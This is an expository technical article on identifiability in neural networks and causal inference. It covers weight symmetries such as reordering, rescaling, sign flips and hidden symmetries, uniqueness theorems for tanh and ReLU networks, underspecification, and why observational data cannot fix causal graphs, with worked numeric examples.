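# Non-identifiable parameters in neural networks and the uniqueness of learned causal structure

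## What does it mean for weights, a causal effect or a causal graph to be identifiable?

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if an unlimited amount of a given kind of data would leave only one possible value for it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the term in 1949. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), he wanted to separate the uncertainty that comes from having too few observations from the uncertainty that would remain with infinitely many. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) state in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* that observations can at most reveal the exact probability distribution of the observed variables, and that statistical inference cannot go beyond that.

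A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Very different weights can give exactly the same outputs. Researchers also use networks to estimate the effects of treatments and to work out which variables cause which. The causal conclusions they draw don't have to be arbitrary just because the weights are, and some are arbitrary for a reason that has nothing to do with the weights.

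### A model as a map

A parametric model maps each setting θ of its parameters to a probability distribution P_θ over the data or, for a network without randomness, to a function f_θ from inputs to outputs. The parameters are identifiable if this map is one-to-one, meaning that two different settings never give the same distribution or function.

The model y = a·b·x fails this test. It describes a very small network in which a hidden unit multiplies the input x by a and the output unit multiplies the result by b. The settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) both compute y = 6x, so no measurement of x and y could tell them apart. But a single observation with nonzero x is enough to find the product ab, which equals y/x.

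Because the map from a network's weights to its function is almost never one-to-one, mathematicians use a weaker definition of identifiability. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) start from an equivalence relation under which related networks always compute the same function. A family of networks is identifiable up to that relation if any two networks in it that compute the same function are related. In the example, call two settings of (a, b) related if multiplying a by some nonzero number λ and dividing b by λ turns one into the other. Any two settings with the same nonzero product are then related. This fails when the product is zero, because (0, 5) and (5, 0) both compute the zero function but no λ turns one into the other.

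Useful identifiability results describe which networks are equivalent in terms of their weights. In larger networks, for example, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections gives an equivalent network. Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that if networks were defined as equivalent whenever they compute the same function, every network would be identifiable by definition, and the result would be uninformative.

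### What non-unique weights leave unique

An equivalence class is the set of all settings that the specified evidence cannot distinguish. For y = 6x it is the curve ab = 6. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, state that a function g(θ) of the parameters is identifiable exactly when it has the same value at every point of each equivalence class. If g is constant on each class, the distribution determines the class and therefore the value of g. If g takes two values within some class, two settings with different values of g produce the same distribution, so no amount of data can determine g.

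The prediction at x = 10 is identifiable, since every setting on the curve gives 60. The sum of squared weights is not identifiable, because it is 13 at (2, 3) and 37 at (1, 6). A training algorithm that favours small weights would end near a = b = √6 or a = b = −√6, but the data don't support those settings over any others on the curve.

The same rule applies to causal questions. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote the standard definition, in which a causal query Q is identifiable under given assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution also give the same answer to Q. This definition does not refer to weights. For example, *Stochastic Neural Networks for Causal Inference with Missing Confounders* (2026) describes a network that estimates a treatment's effect when some common causes of treatment and outcome are missing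 from the data. The weights and the reconstructed missing variables may be non-unique, but the average outcome under a given treatment is the same throughout each equivalence class. This result holds within the family of models that the method assumes, so it is a weaker guarantee than identification from the distribution alone.

So asking whether a model is identifiable is usually too vague. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), which deals with learned models of a system's variables and mechanisms, recommends stating identifiability for a particular component and use. The assumptions should be stated too, because they determine how large the classes are. For example, assuming a = 1 gives b = 6. Koopmans and Reiersol warned that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps from simplicity, but never from the wish to make an interesting quantity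 identifiable.

### Rothenberg's rank test

Finding the equivalence class by hand is feasible with two weights but not with two million. Rothenberg's *Identification in Parametric Models* (1971) gives a test that uses only derivatives. The test is local, meaning that it checks whether some small neighbourhood of θ is free of other settings with the same distribution. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters, singly and in combination. Under mild conditions, θ is locally identifiable if and only if this matrix is nonsingular, which means that its rank equals the number of parameters.

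We can apply the test to the example by adding noise, so that y = abx + ε, where ε is standard normal and independent of x. The derivative of the log-likelihood is (y − abx)·bx with respect to a, and (y − abx)·ax with respect to b. Multiplying these in pairs and averaging gives the information matrix, which is the average of x² times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is proportional to a²b² − (ab)², which is 0 for every a and b. At (2, 3), leaving out the factor of average x², the rows are (9, 6) and (6, 4). The first is 1.5 times the second, so the rank is 1, but identifiability would need rank 2.

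The matrix also shows how the weights can change with almost no effect on the product. It sends the direction (2, −3) to zero, and a small step that way, to (2.02, 2.97), changes the product only from 6 to 5.9994. A step of the same size in the direction (3, 2), to (2.03, 3.02), changes it to 6.1306. The product is the one identifiable combination of the weights. For a network, the highest rank that the matrix of output derivatives can reach is called the functional dimension. It is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function, and it equals 1 in this example. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses this definition.

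Two variants of the example show the test's limits. In y = a²x, the information at a = 2 is positive, so a is locally identifiable there, but a = −2 gives the same function. In y = θ³x, every value of θ gives a different function, but the information is zero at θ = 0. The full theorem excludes this second case by requiring the rank of the information matrix to stay constant near the point, a condition explained in the online notes *Rothenberg (1971)*.

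Full rank does not guarantee a usable estimate either. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024), a study of power systems, examines all the eigenvalues of the information matrix, because small ones mark combinations of parameters that hardly affect the model's output. Maclaren and Nicholson argue more generally that identifiability guarantees a unique answer but not a stable one. For example, a distribution determines its mean, but moving one millionth of the probability from zero to one billion raises the mean by a thousand, and a sample of ordinary size would probably contain no sign of the change.

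### Networks that fit their data exactly

A practical network has many layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum, z, of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, such as max(0, z). An image classifier built like this takes the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and returns, say, the probability that it shows a cow.

Such networks are usually over-parameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training data. A network with ten million weights trained on ten thousand photographs would not be unusual. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, describe deep networks as over-parameterised by design, so they look for uniqueness in the functions that networks compute instead of in their weights.

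With so much freedom, a network can often interpolate, meaning it fits every training example exactly. But functions that fit the same examples can differ elsewhere. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), but at x = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) traces this observation to Leibniz, who remarked that every scatter of ink spots on a page fits some equation, but that the equation deserves to be called a law only if it is simple.

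### Causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and we assume here that it has no cycles. An intervention changes the system from outside. The intervention do(X = x) sets X to x, which in the model means replacing the equation for X with the constant x.

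Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate these ideas with two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait. One gene is a cause of the trait, so knocking it out lowers the trait. Knocking out the other gene has no effect on it, because that gene only shares a cause with the trait. The shared cause is called a confounder, and the association it creates is called confounding.

Let X be a gene's activity and Y the trait, both measured as deviations from their averages, and suppose a knock-out sets X to −4, written do(X = −4). In the three models below, all noise terms U are independent and normal with mean zero.

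| Causal graph | Equations | Noise variances | Mean of Y after do(X = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X := U₁; Y := 0.5X + U₂ | 2 and 1.5 | −2 |
| X ← Z → Y, with Z unobserved | Z := U₀; X := Z + U₁; Y := Z + U₂ | 1, 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Y → X | Y := U₂; X := 0.5Y + U₁ | 2 for U₂, 1.5 for U₁ | 0 |

In every row X and Y have variance 2 and covariance 1. Means, variances and covariance determine a normal distribution, so the models are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same distribution of passively observed data. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.5 in every row, but that slope is the effect of changing X only in the top row. *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) describes this as a difference in targets, where ordinary prediction targets the distribution of y given an observed x and causal learning targets the distribution of y given do(x).

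An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as one hospital or one region. For the cow classifier, photographs from pastures might form one environment and photographs from beaches another. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts cows in the pasture photographs but not in the beach ones. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that a vision system may fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

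### Three gaps

Between a trained network and a causal conclusion lie three separate failures of uniqueness, which discussions of "non-identifiable" networks easily run together.

Different weights can compute the same function, as in y = abx, where different values of a and b can have the same product. More data cannot distinguish between these weights, because they give the same output for every possible input. This is harmless for anyone who cares only about what the function computes.

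Finite data don't determine a function, since both a line and a curve can pass through the same three points. More data can narrow the possibilities. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give a classical bound on how far a classifier's error on new examples can exceed its training error. For straight-line classifiers in the plane, at 95 per cent confidence, it is about 0.16 with a thousand examples and 0.02 with a hundred thousand. The bound grows with the flexibility of the class of functions, so it is weak for a very flexible network, and it requires new examples to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Even unlimited photographs of pastures don't determine how the classifier behaves on photographs of beaches. This leads to underspecification, in which one training procedure can return many predictors with equal held-out accuracy but different behaviour elsewhere.

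The table shows the gap between a distribution and a causal model, which remains even with infinite observational data because each new pair (X, Y) is exactly as probable under one graph as under the others. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) proves this for two-variable linear models with normal noise by giving an explicit formula that turns any parameters for one direction of the arrow into parameters for the opposite direction with an identical likelihood. According to *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025), every ordering of unrestricted binary variables from causes to effects has a model that reproduces the observed distribution exactly, and ten variables have 3,628,800 orderings. With three or more variables, observational data can sometimes rule out particular graphs, but even full knowledge of the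 distribution cannot distinguish the true graph from the others in its equivalence class (*Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, 2020).

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, contrasts causal assumptions with Bayesian priors on ordinary parameters. The influence of a prior tends to fade as the sample grows, but sensitivity to a causal assumption stays substantial at any sample size. For the same reason, flexible networks cannot learn intervention effects from observational data alone, however well they fit the data.

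Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. Fitting y = bx to data from the confounded model in the table gives b = 0.5 every time, so the weight and the function are both unique, but the fitted model still predicts the wrong result for the knock-out. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name the two properties involved in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same answer, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that the answer matches something in the process that generated the data.

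New kinds of data can help when more data of the same kind cannot. A knock-out experiment would single out the model X → Y, because only that model predicts a fall in the trait. The other two models both predict no change, so separating them would require an intervention on Y. Assumptions about the shape of the distributions can also help. In an example from Koopmans and Reiersol, two quantities lie on a straight line, and both are measured with normally distributed error. If the true quantities are also normal, any slope is compatible with the joint distribution of the measurements. If the measurements have a suitable non-normal distribution, that distribution determines the slope uniquely.

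## Which changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged?

For many networks, the function determines the weights up to a few simple operations, such as reordering the neurons. In other networks of the same size, the particular values of the weights allow additional changes that leave the function the same. Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have been working out which networks allow these additional changes.

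### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single output computes

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c.

Here σ is the fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, an outgoing weight vᵢ and an added constant bᵢ, called its bias. The output unit's bias is c.

Any two neurons in the same hidden layer can swap places, along with their weights, without changing the network's function, because the next layer sums their contributions and the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 100 neurons has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings, and all of them give the same function. The same holds for every hidden layer of a deeper network.

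ReLU networks use the activation function max(0, z), and max(0, λz) equals λ·max(0, z) for any positive λ. We can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the network's function. With λ = 2, for example, the neuron 3·max(0, 2x − 1) becomes 1.5·max(0, 4x − 2). Both expressions are zero up to x = 0.5, and both equal 9 at x = 2. Since λ can be any positive number, each hidden neuron has a curve of equivalent settings. Negative values of λ don't work, because max(0, −z) is not −max(0, z).

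The activation function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 3·tanh(2x − 1) equals −3·tanh(1 − 2x). Rescaling doesn't work for tanh, since tanh(2z) is not 2·tanh(z). A layer of three tanh neurons has 48 equivalent settings, because the neurons can be ordered in 3! ways and their signs chosen in 2³ ways, whereas a layer of three ReLU neurons has infinitely many.

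*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), traces these operations to a common pattern. If transforming a layer's weighted sums changes its activations in a matching way, the next layer can undo the change. Without an activation function, any invertible matrix g would work, because W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁). Other components have their own symmetries. For example, the softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, gives the same result when every score rises by the same amount, as from (2, 1) to (5, 4), so adding one vector to every row of the final weight matrix has no effect.

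### Surplus neurons

If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, their outputs are always equal, so the network's function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. For example, 3·max(0, 2x − 1) equals s·max(0, 2x − 1) + (3 − s)·max(0, 2x − 1) for every s, so the outgoing weights could be 1 and 2, or 100 and −97.

A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero allows even more changes, because its incoming weights can take any values. If a neuron's incoming weights are all zero, its output is constant, so removing the neuron and adjusting the output bias leaves the function unchanged. These three kinds of redundancy exist for almost any activation function, as Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*.

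In all three cases a smaller network could compute the same function. Uniqueness theorems therefore have to exclude networks that can be reduced in this way, or show that they are rare.

### Uniqueness theorems for tanh networks

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved the classic result for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output. He assumed that no neuron is idle or constant and that no two neurons could merge into one, which for tanh also rules out pairs whose incoming weights and biases are opposites. Under these conditions, the function determines the weights up to reordering the neurons and sign flips.

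In 1994, Charles Fefferman extended this to tanh networks of any depth, provided the weights avoid certain exceptional values. Under his conditions, the function also determines the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.

Vlačić and Bölcskei allow other activation functions. They derive a network's symmetries from linear relations between stretched and shifted copies of the activation function, such as tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0. According to Grillo and Montúfar, this list of symmetries is complete except where some non-trivial network computes the zero function. For ReLU, Vlačić and Bölcskei indicated that relations of another kind would also be needed.

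### Reading weights from kinks

ReLU functions consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the weights can be partly recovered from those kinks. The graph of 3·max(0, 2x − 1) is level up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 6. The position of the kink gives the ratio of bias to incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the product of the outgoing and incoming weights, 3 × 2. Only the relative scale of the two weights remains undetermined, because of the rescaling symmetry.

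The kink doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, however. The function 3·max(0, 1 − 2x) also has a kink at 0.5, where its slope rises by 6, from −6 to 0. The two functions differ by the straight line 6x − 3, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. In a network with several neurons, such straight lines can cancel. Ramakrishnan gives this pair of networks with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

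f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) + max(0, −x₁ − 1) + max(0, −x₂ − 1) − 6

g(x) = max(0, 2 − x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 1) + max(0, x₂ + 1) − 10

All three neurons of f are flipped in g. The straight lines add up to (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + (−x₁ − 1) + (−x₂ − 1) = −4, and changing the output bias from −6 to −10 exactly offsets this. So f and g are the same function, though no reordering or positive rescaling turns one set of weights into the other. Equivalences that reordering and rescaling can't produce are called hidden symmetries.

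Ramakrishnan proves that if two ReLU networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, their weights differ only through reordering, rescaling, surplus neurons, or a cancellation based on max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Surplus neurons and cancellations require the weights to satisfy exact equations, which weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution do with probability zero. Almost all weight settings of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network are therefore identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. In the example, changing the weight on x₁ in the first neuron of f from 1 to 1.1 makes the weights unique in this sense.

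### Deeper ReLU networks

With two inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a straight line in the input plane. A neuron in the second layer also switches at a line, but that line bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line, because the neuron's weighted sum changes slope there. Where two lines cross, the one that bends therefore belongs to the later layer. With more inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the bends distinguish the layers in the same way.

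David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry in 2020 to reconstruct the weights of deep ReLU networks. Their method works only if the hyperplanes of every two neurons in adjacent layers cross and the kinks near the crossings remain visible in the network's output. Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in the same year that weights meeting such conditions exist when no layer is wider than the one before it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick concluded in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) that when every layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries.

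These results are weaker than they first appear. Grillo and Montúfar distinguish whether a set of weights is unique among all weights, among generic weights, or only among weights that meet the conditions of the reconstruction method. Generic weights have no exact coincidences, such as products of weights that cancel. Phuong and Lampert established uniqueness among generic weights. Rolnick and Kording's method rules out only other weights that meet its conditions, and Grigsby and colleagues' argument relies on that method. Ramakrishnan's pair of networks shows that the difference matters, since f satisfies the geometric conditions of a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries* but still has a hidden symmetry. Grillo and Montúfar also found that the paper's construction doesn't appear to keep all the necessary crossings visible, because a later layer can be entirely inactive near one.

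### An identifiable region in almost every architecture

Grillo and Montúfar prove the strongest claim for nearly all architectures. If the input and every hidden layer of a ReLU network have width at least two, there is a nonempty open set of weights that are identifiable among all weights, up to reordering and rescaling. Because the set is open, these weights remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change.

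The proof starts by building a suitable network layer by layer. Inside a bounded region of input space, the neurons of a layer switch on along nearly parallel hyperplanes, and the next layer's hyperplanes cross all of them. Each layer has at least one active neuron at every input in the region. If all of a layer's neurons were off, the layer would output zeros and erase any kink that earlier layers made there. Rolnick and Kording's method then recovers the weights, except that it doesn't determine on which side each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. Flipping these sides could leave the function unchanged only if certain cancellations occurred, and generic weights rule those out.

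If other generic weights compute the same function, they produce the same visible kinks with the same bends. They therefore also meet the method's conditions, and the method returns the same weights in both cases. Non-generic weights form a set of lower dimension, and so do the functions they compute. A slightly smaller open set of weights therefore contains none that compute those functions.

Each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the network's function, which removes one dimension per neuron. The functional dimension is therefore at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. On the open set, rescaling is the only continuous change to the parameters that preserves the function, so the functional dimension equals this maximum.

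A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 6 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and 1 output bias, for a total of 13 parameters. Subtracting one for each hidden neuron gives a functional dimension of 10. We can also count these dimensions directly. Each neuron needs two numbers to describe its line in the input plane and one for the change of slope across that line. The three neurons account for nine dimensions, and the output bias is the tenth.

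Layers with a single neuron remain an open problem. Everything after such a layer depends on one number, so later hyperplanes cannot cross as the proof requires. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures of this kind have no identifiable weights.

### An open set can be small

An open set need not contain almost all weights, just as the open interval from 0 to 0.001 covers only a tiny part of the number line. Grillo and Montúfar show that deeper networks can differ from one-hidden-layer networks in this respect. They consider networks with at least two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers, with at least four neurons in the last hidden layer and at least two in each of the others. Every such architecture has an open set of identifiable weights. It also has another open set of weights that have continuous hidden symmetries even though they are minimal, meaning that no network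 with fewer neurons in some of its layers computes the same function.

This extra freedom comes from neurons that are always active. The outputs u and v of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative, so a neuron that takes them as inputs with positive weights and a positive bias is always active. For example, p = max(0, u + 2v + 1) and q = max(0, 2u + v + 1) always equal the linear functions inside them. If computing the network's outputs requires both p and q, we can replace q with q + 0.1p, which is also a neuron with positive weights and bias, and subtract 0.1p in the next layer to recover q. Any sufficiently small number would work in place of 0.1. Neither neuron can be removed, because p and q are independent linear functions and a single always-active neuron supplies only one.

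So removing surplus neurons does not guarantee unique weights in a ReLU network, as it does in Sussmann's setting.

### How common are hidden symmetries?

Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, answer this exactly for ReLU networks with two hidden layers, where the first hidden layer has at least two neurons but no more than there are inputs. For generic weights, identifiability depends only on the signs of the second layer's incoming weights and biases. There are three ways for it to fail:

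- A second-layer neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias. It never switches on, so small changes to its weights have no effect.
- A second-layer neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias. It is always on, and raising its bias has the same effect as changing the output bias.
- All second-layer neurons have a positive weight on the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and their biases are negative.

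In the last, less obvious case, a first-layer neuron's kink moves without changing the network's output. For example, in max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) − 1), the neuron max(0, x₁) has its kink at x₁ = 0, but the second-layer neuron is off there, so the kink doesn't appear in the output. We can move it to x₁ = −4 and adjust the second-layer bias to match, which gives max(0, max(0, x₁ + 4) − max(0, x₂) − 5). The two formulas agree everywhere. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, for instance, both give 1.

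With two neurons in each hidden layer, the second layer has four incoming weights and two biases, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sign patterns. For each neuron, six of the eight patterns avoid the always-off and always-on cases, which leaves 36 combinations. Two of those hide a first-layer kink, and the remaining 34 make up about 53 per cent of the volume of any ball around the origin in weight space. This share is much higher for wider layers, because the weights in a long row rarely all have the same sign. For two hidden layers of ten neurons and at least ten inputs, the lower bound of Gegenfurtner and colleagues is about 99 per cent.

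A deep ReLU network can be non-identifiable even when each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct examples with three hidden layers.

Grigsby and colleagues describe several mechanisms that apply in deeper networks. For example, if two neurons in adjacent layers are never active for the same input, the weight between them has no effect. If the outputs of a layer all lie in a flat subspace, the hyperplane of a neuron in the next layer can be tilted around that subspace without changing what the neuron computes. They also state that hidden symmetries occupy a positive volume in every architecture with at least one hidden layer. Ramakrishnan's theorem contradicts this for a single hidden layer, so the statement should be restricted to networks with at least two.

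Grigsby and colleagues also estimated how often random networks reach the maximal functional dimension. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 random weight settings using a standard initialisation method and computed the rank of the matrix of output derivatives over a large sample of inputs. The input had the same width as the hidden layers.

| Width of input and hidden layers | Maximal dimension, three hidden layers | Maximal dimension, five hidden layers |
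|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

A finite sample of inputs can miss some dimensions, so the true shares of networks with maximum functional dimension may be higher. Reaching the maximum rules out continuous hidden symmetries near the given weights, but distant weights could still compute the same function. The improvement with width depends on the input dimension growing too, and with that dimension fixed at five, wider hidden layers made the maximum slightly less common. The networks were untrained, and Grigsby and colleagues leave open how functional dimension changes during training.

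### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a much larger built-in symmetry. Their attention layers compute how strongly each element of a sequence draws on every other element. One weight matrix turns an element into a vector called a query, another turns it into a vector called a key, and the inner product of a query and a key gives the score. Only the product of the two matrices affects the scores. As Zhao and colleagues explain, we can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix without changing the scores if we multiply the key matrix by the matching inverse. If queries and keys had only one dimension, this would be the example y = abx from the previous section.

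In practice, queries and keys have many dimensions, and an attention layer usually contains several copies of this mechanism, called heads. With 64-dimensional queries, the invertible matrices add 64² = 4,096 continuous degrees of freedom per head, while rescaling adds only 64 in a ReLU layer with 64 neurons. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, and the ordinary layers between attention layers add their own symmetries.

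A transformer's weights can change in at least the ways listed here without changing its function. Grillo and Montúfar say that researchers have only recently started to classify transformer symmetries, so the results for ReLU networks don't carry over to language models.

### From the whole function to finite data

All these uniqueness theorems assume the function is known, at least throughout some region of input space. Detecting a kink requires evaluating the function on both sides of it. Training data supply values at only finitely many inputs, which do not determine the function, and Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite data among their open questions.

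Applying a symmetry never changes a network's predictions, even for inputs unlike any in the training data, so it cannot change an estimate of a causal effect that uses only the network's outputs. But a method that infers causes from the weights can give different results for the same function. For example, if rescaling changes an incoming weight from 2 to 4, a method that draws an arrow wherever a weight exceeds 3 will draw a different graph.

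## How differently can networks behave when they fit the same data?

The training data constrain a network's weights only through one equation per example, so how much the weights can still vary depends on how many of those equations are independent.

### Counting equations

Suppose a network with one output and p weights, including biases, must fit n training examples exactly. Each example gives one equation in the weights, f_θ(xᵢ) = yᵢ. Each equation usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, as ab = 6 reduces the plane of pairs (a, b) to a curve. The weights that fit all n examples should therefore form a set of dimension p − n. With ten million weights and ten thousand examples, that set has 9,990,000 dimensions.

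Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for networks with smooth activation functions and more weights than examples. The proof requires the matrix of derivatives of the n outputs with respect to the p weights to have rank n at every solution, which means that small changes to the weights can move the n outputs independently.

The condition fails for the network y = abcx with the examples (1, 6) and (2, 12). Three weights and two examples should leave a one-dimensional set of solutions, but both examples require abc = 6, so the solutions form a two-dimensional surface. Changing the second label from 12 to 12.1 removes this coincidence, because then no weights fit both examples. Cooper shows that an arbitrarily small change to the labels can always remove such coincidences, after which the set of exact fits either is empty or has dimension p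 − n.

An exact fit exists if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples and the activation function is a smoothed version of ReLU. In Cooper's construction for one hidden layer, every neuron computes the same weighted sum of the inputs, which arranges the examples along a line. The biases make each neuron switch on just before a different example. We can then choose the outgoing weights one by one, since each new neuron corrects the output for its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. A follow-up paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), gives the dimension of the set of exact fits as p − bn for a network with p parameters and b outputs trained on n examples, and predicts that exact fits exist at much smaller widths.

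The number p − n overstates how much the function can vary, because some of these dimensions are weight symmetries. The ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden neurons in the previous section has 13 parameters and a functional dimension of 10. If it fits four examples, none of them on a kink, and meets the rank condition, the nearby solutions form a nine-dimensional set. Three of those dimensions are rescalings, which leaves six independent ways to change the function without changing its output on the four examples.

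### When a finite sample fixes the weights

With enough suitable examples, rescaling is the only remaining ambiguity in the weights. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) call a network's weights locally identifiable from a sample if all sufficiently close weights that give the same outputs on that sample are positive rescalings of them. They give conditions for local identifiability that a computer can check for any particular sample.

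Holding one outgoing weight of each hidden neuron constant eliminates rescaling. The derivatives of the outputs on the sample with respect to the remaining parameters then form a matrix. If its rank equals the number of remaining parameters, the weights are locally identifiable. This test closely resembles Rothenberg's but uses a finite sample instead of the full distribution.

In the example network, holding three weights constant leaves 10 parameters, so the sample must contain at least 10 examples. Even 10 may be too few, because if a hidden neuron is off for all of them, its incoming weights don't affect the outputs and the rank falls below 10.

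Bona-Pellissier and colleagues add a second condition, because a low rank alone doesn't prove that the weights can vary. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any example, each output is a linear function of products of weights along paths through the network. The sample therefore gives a system of linear equations for these products. If the matrix of derivatives has the same rank as this system, and that rank is less than the number of remaining parameters, the weights are not locally identifiable. Both results exclude a set of weights with zero volume. The linear system's rank takes a lot of computation to find, because there are typically many more paths than examples.

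A network with fewer training outputs than remaining parameters can't satisfy the sufficient condition, so for heavily over-parameterised networks the useful question is how the exact fits differ.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a core input c and a spurious input s are always equal in the training data, and y = c. For the cow classifier, c could represent the animal's shape and s the grass. The linear predictor w₁c + w₂s fits every example if w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the exact fits are the predictors t·c + (1 − t)·s, where t can be any number.

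All of these predictors agree whenever c = s, so they agree on any held-out data from the same source. But raising s by 1 while holding c fixed leaves y unchanged and changes the predictor's output by 1 − t, which is 0 when t = 1 and 1 when t = 0.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If both weights start at zero, it adjusts them identically, because c and s are equal in every example. The weights stay equal and end at 1/2 each, so t = 1/2. This is the minimum-norm solution, meaning the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The sum is 0.5 at t = 1/2 and 1 at t = 1.

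The result depends on details of training that have nothing to do with the causes of y. If the weights start at 0.9 and −0.3, gradient descent preserves their difference of 1.2 and ends at 1.1 and −0.1. The result also depends on units. If we record s in units half as large, its recorded value is always 2c, and gradient descent starting from zero ends at weights of 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to t = 0.2 in the original units.

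More examples with c = s would not change any of this, but a single example with c = 1, s = 0 and y = 1 would force t = 1.

In larger networks, choosing the minimum-norm solution doesn't guarantee that two training runs behave alike. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) analyses networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training selects the minimum-norm outgoing weights that fit the data. In the limit of many neurons and examples, two such networks with different random weights have the same error on new data from the training distribution. But a small shift of the inputs, designed to raise one network's error, can roughly triple that error and barely affect the other network's.

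### Equal fits, different interventions

The same ambiguity can arise with two parameters that both have a causal meaning. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not either β or D alone. In a simulation, two parameter settings fitted the early data equally well, but their predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

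For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.1 per day, and so does β = 0.15 with D = 20. But about 6 per cent of the population are infected at the peak in the first case, and about 30 per cent in the second. An epidemic grows at first only if βD, the average number of people each infected person infects, exceeds 1. An intervention that halves β reduces this number from 1.5 to 0.75 in the first case, which ends the epidemic, but from 3 to 1.5 in the second, where the epidemic continues to grow.

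Like the inputs c and s, many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell which affect a trait and which only accompany those that do. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using different representatives from clusters of correlated variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on a group classified as "non-British". Their rankings in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

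### Rashomon sets and underspecification

The Rashomon set of a class of models contains every model in the class whose error is below some threshold. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) distinguishes two ways that models in this set can disagree. Predictive multiplicity means that they make conflicting predictions on data from the training distribution. The paper uses "underspecification" for conflicting predictions on data from other distributions.

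For the predictors w₁c + w₂s, the Rashomon set is a narrow band around the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The predictors on that line fit the data exactly and agree whenever c = s, so they show no predictive multiplicity, but they are severely underspecified. Held-out accuracy can't help us choose among them because it is the same for all of them.

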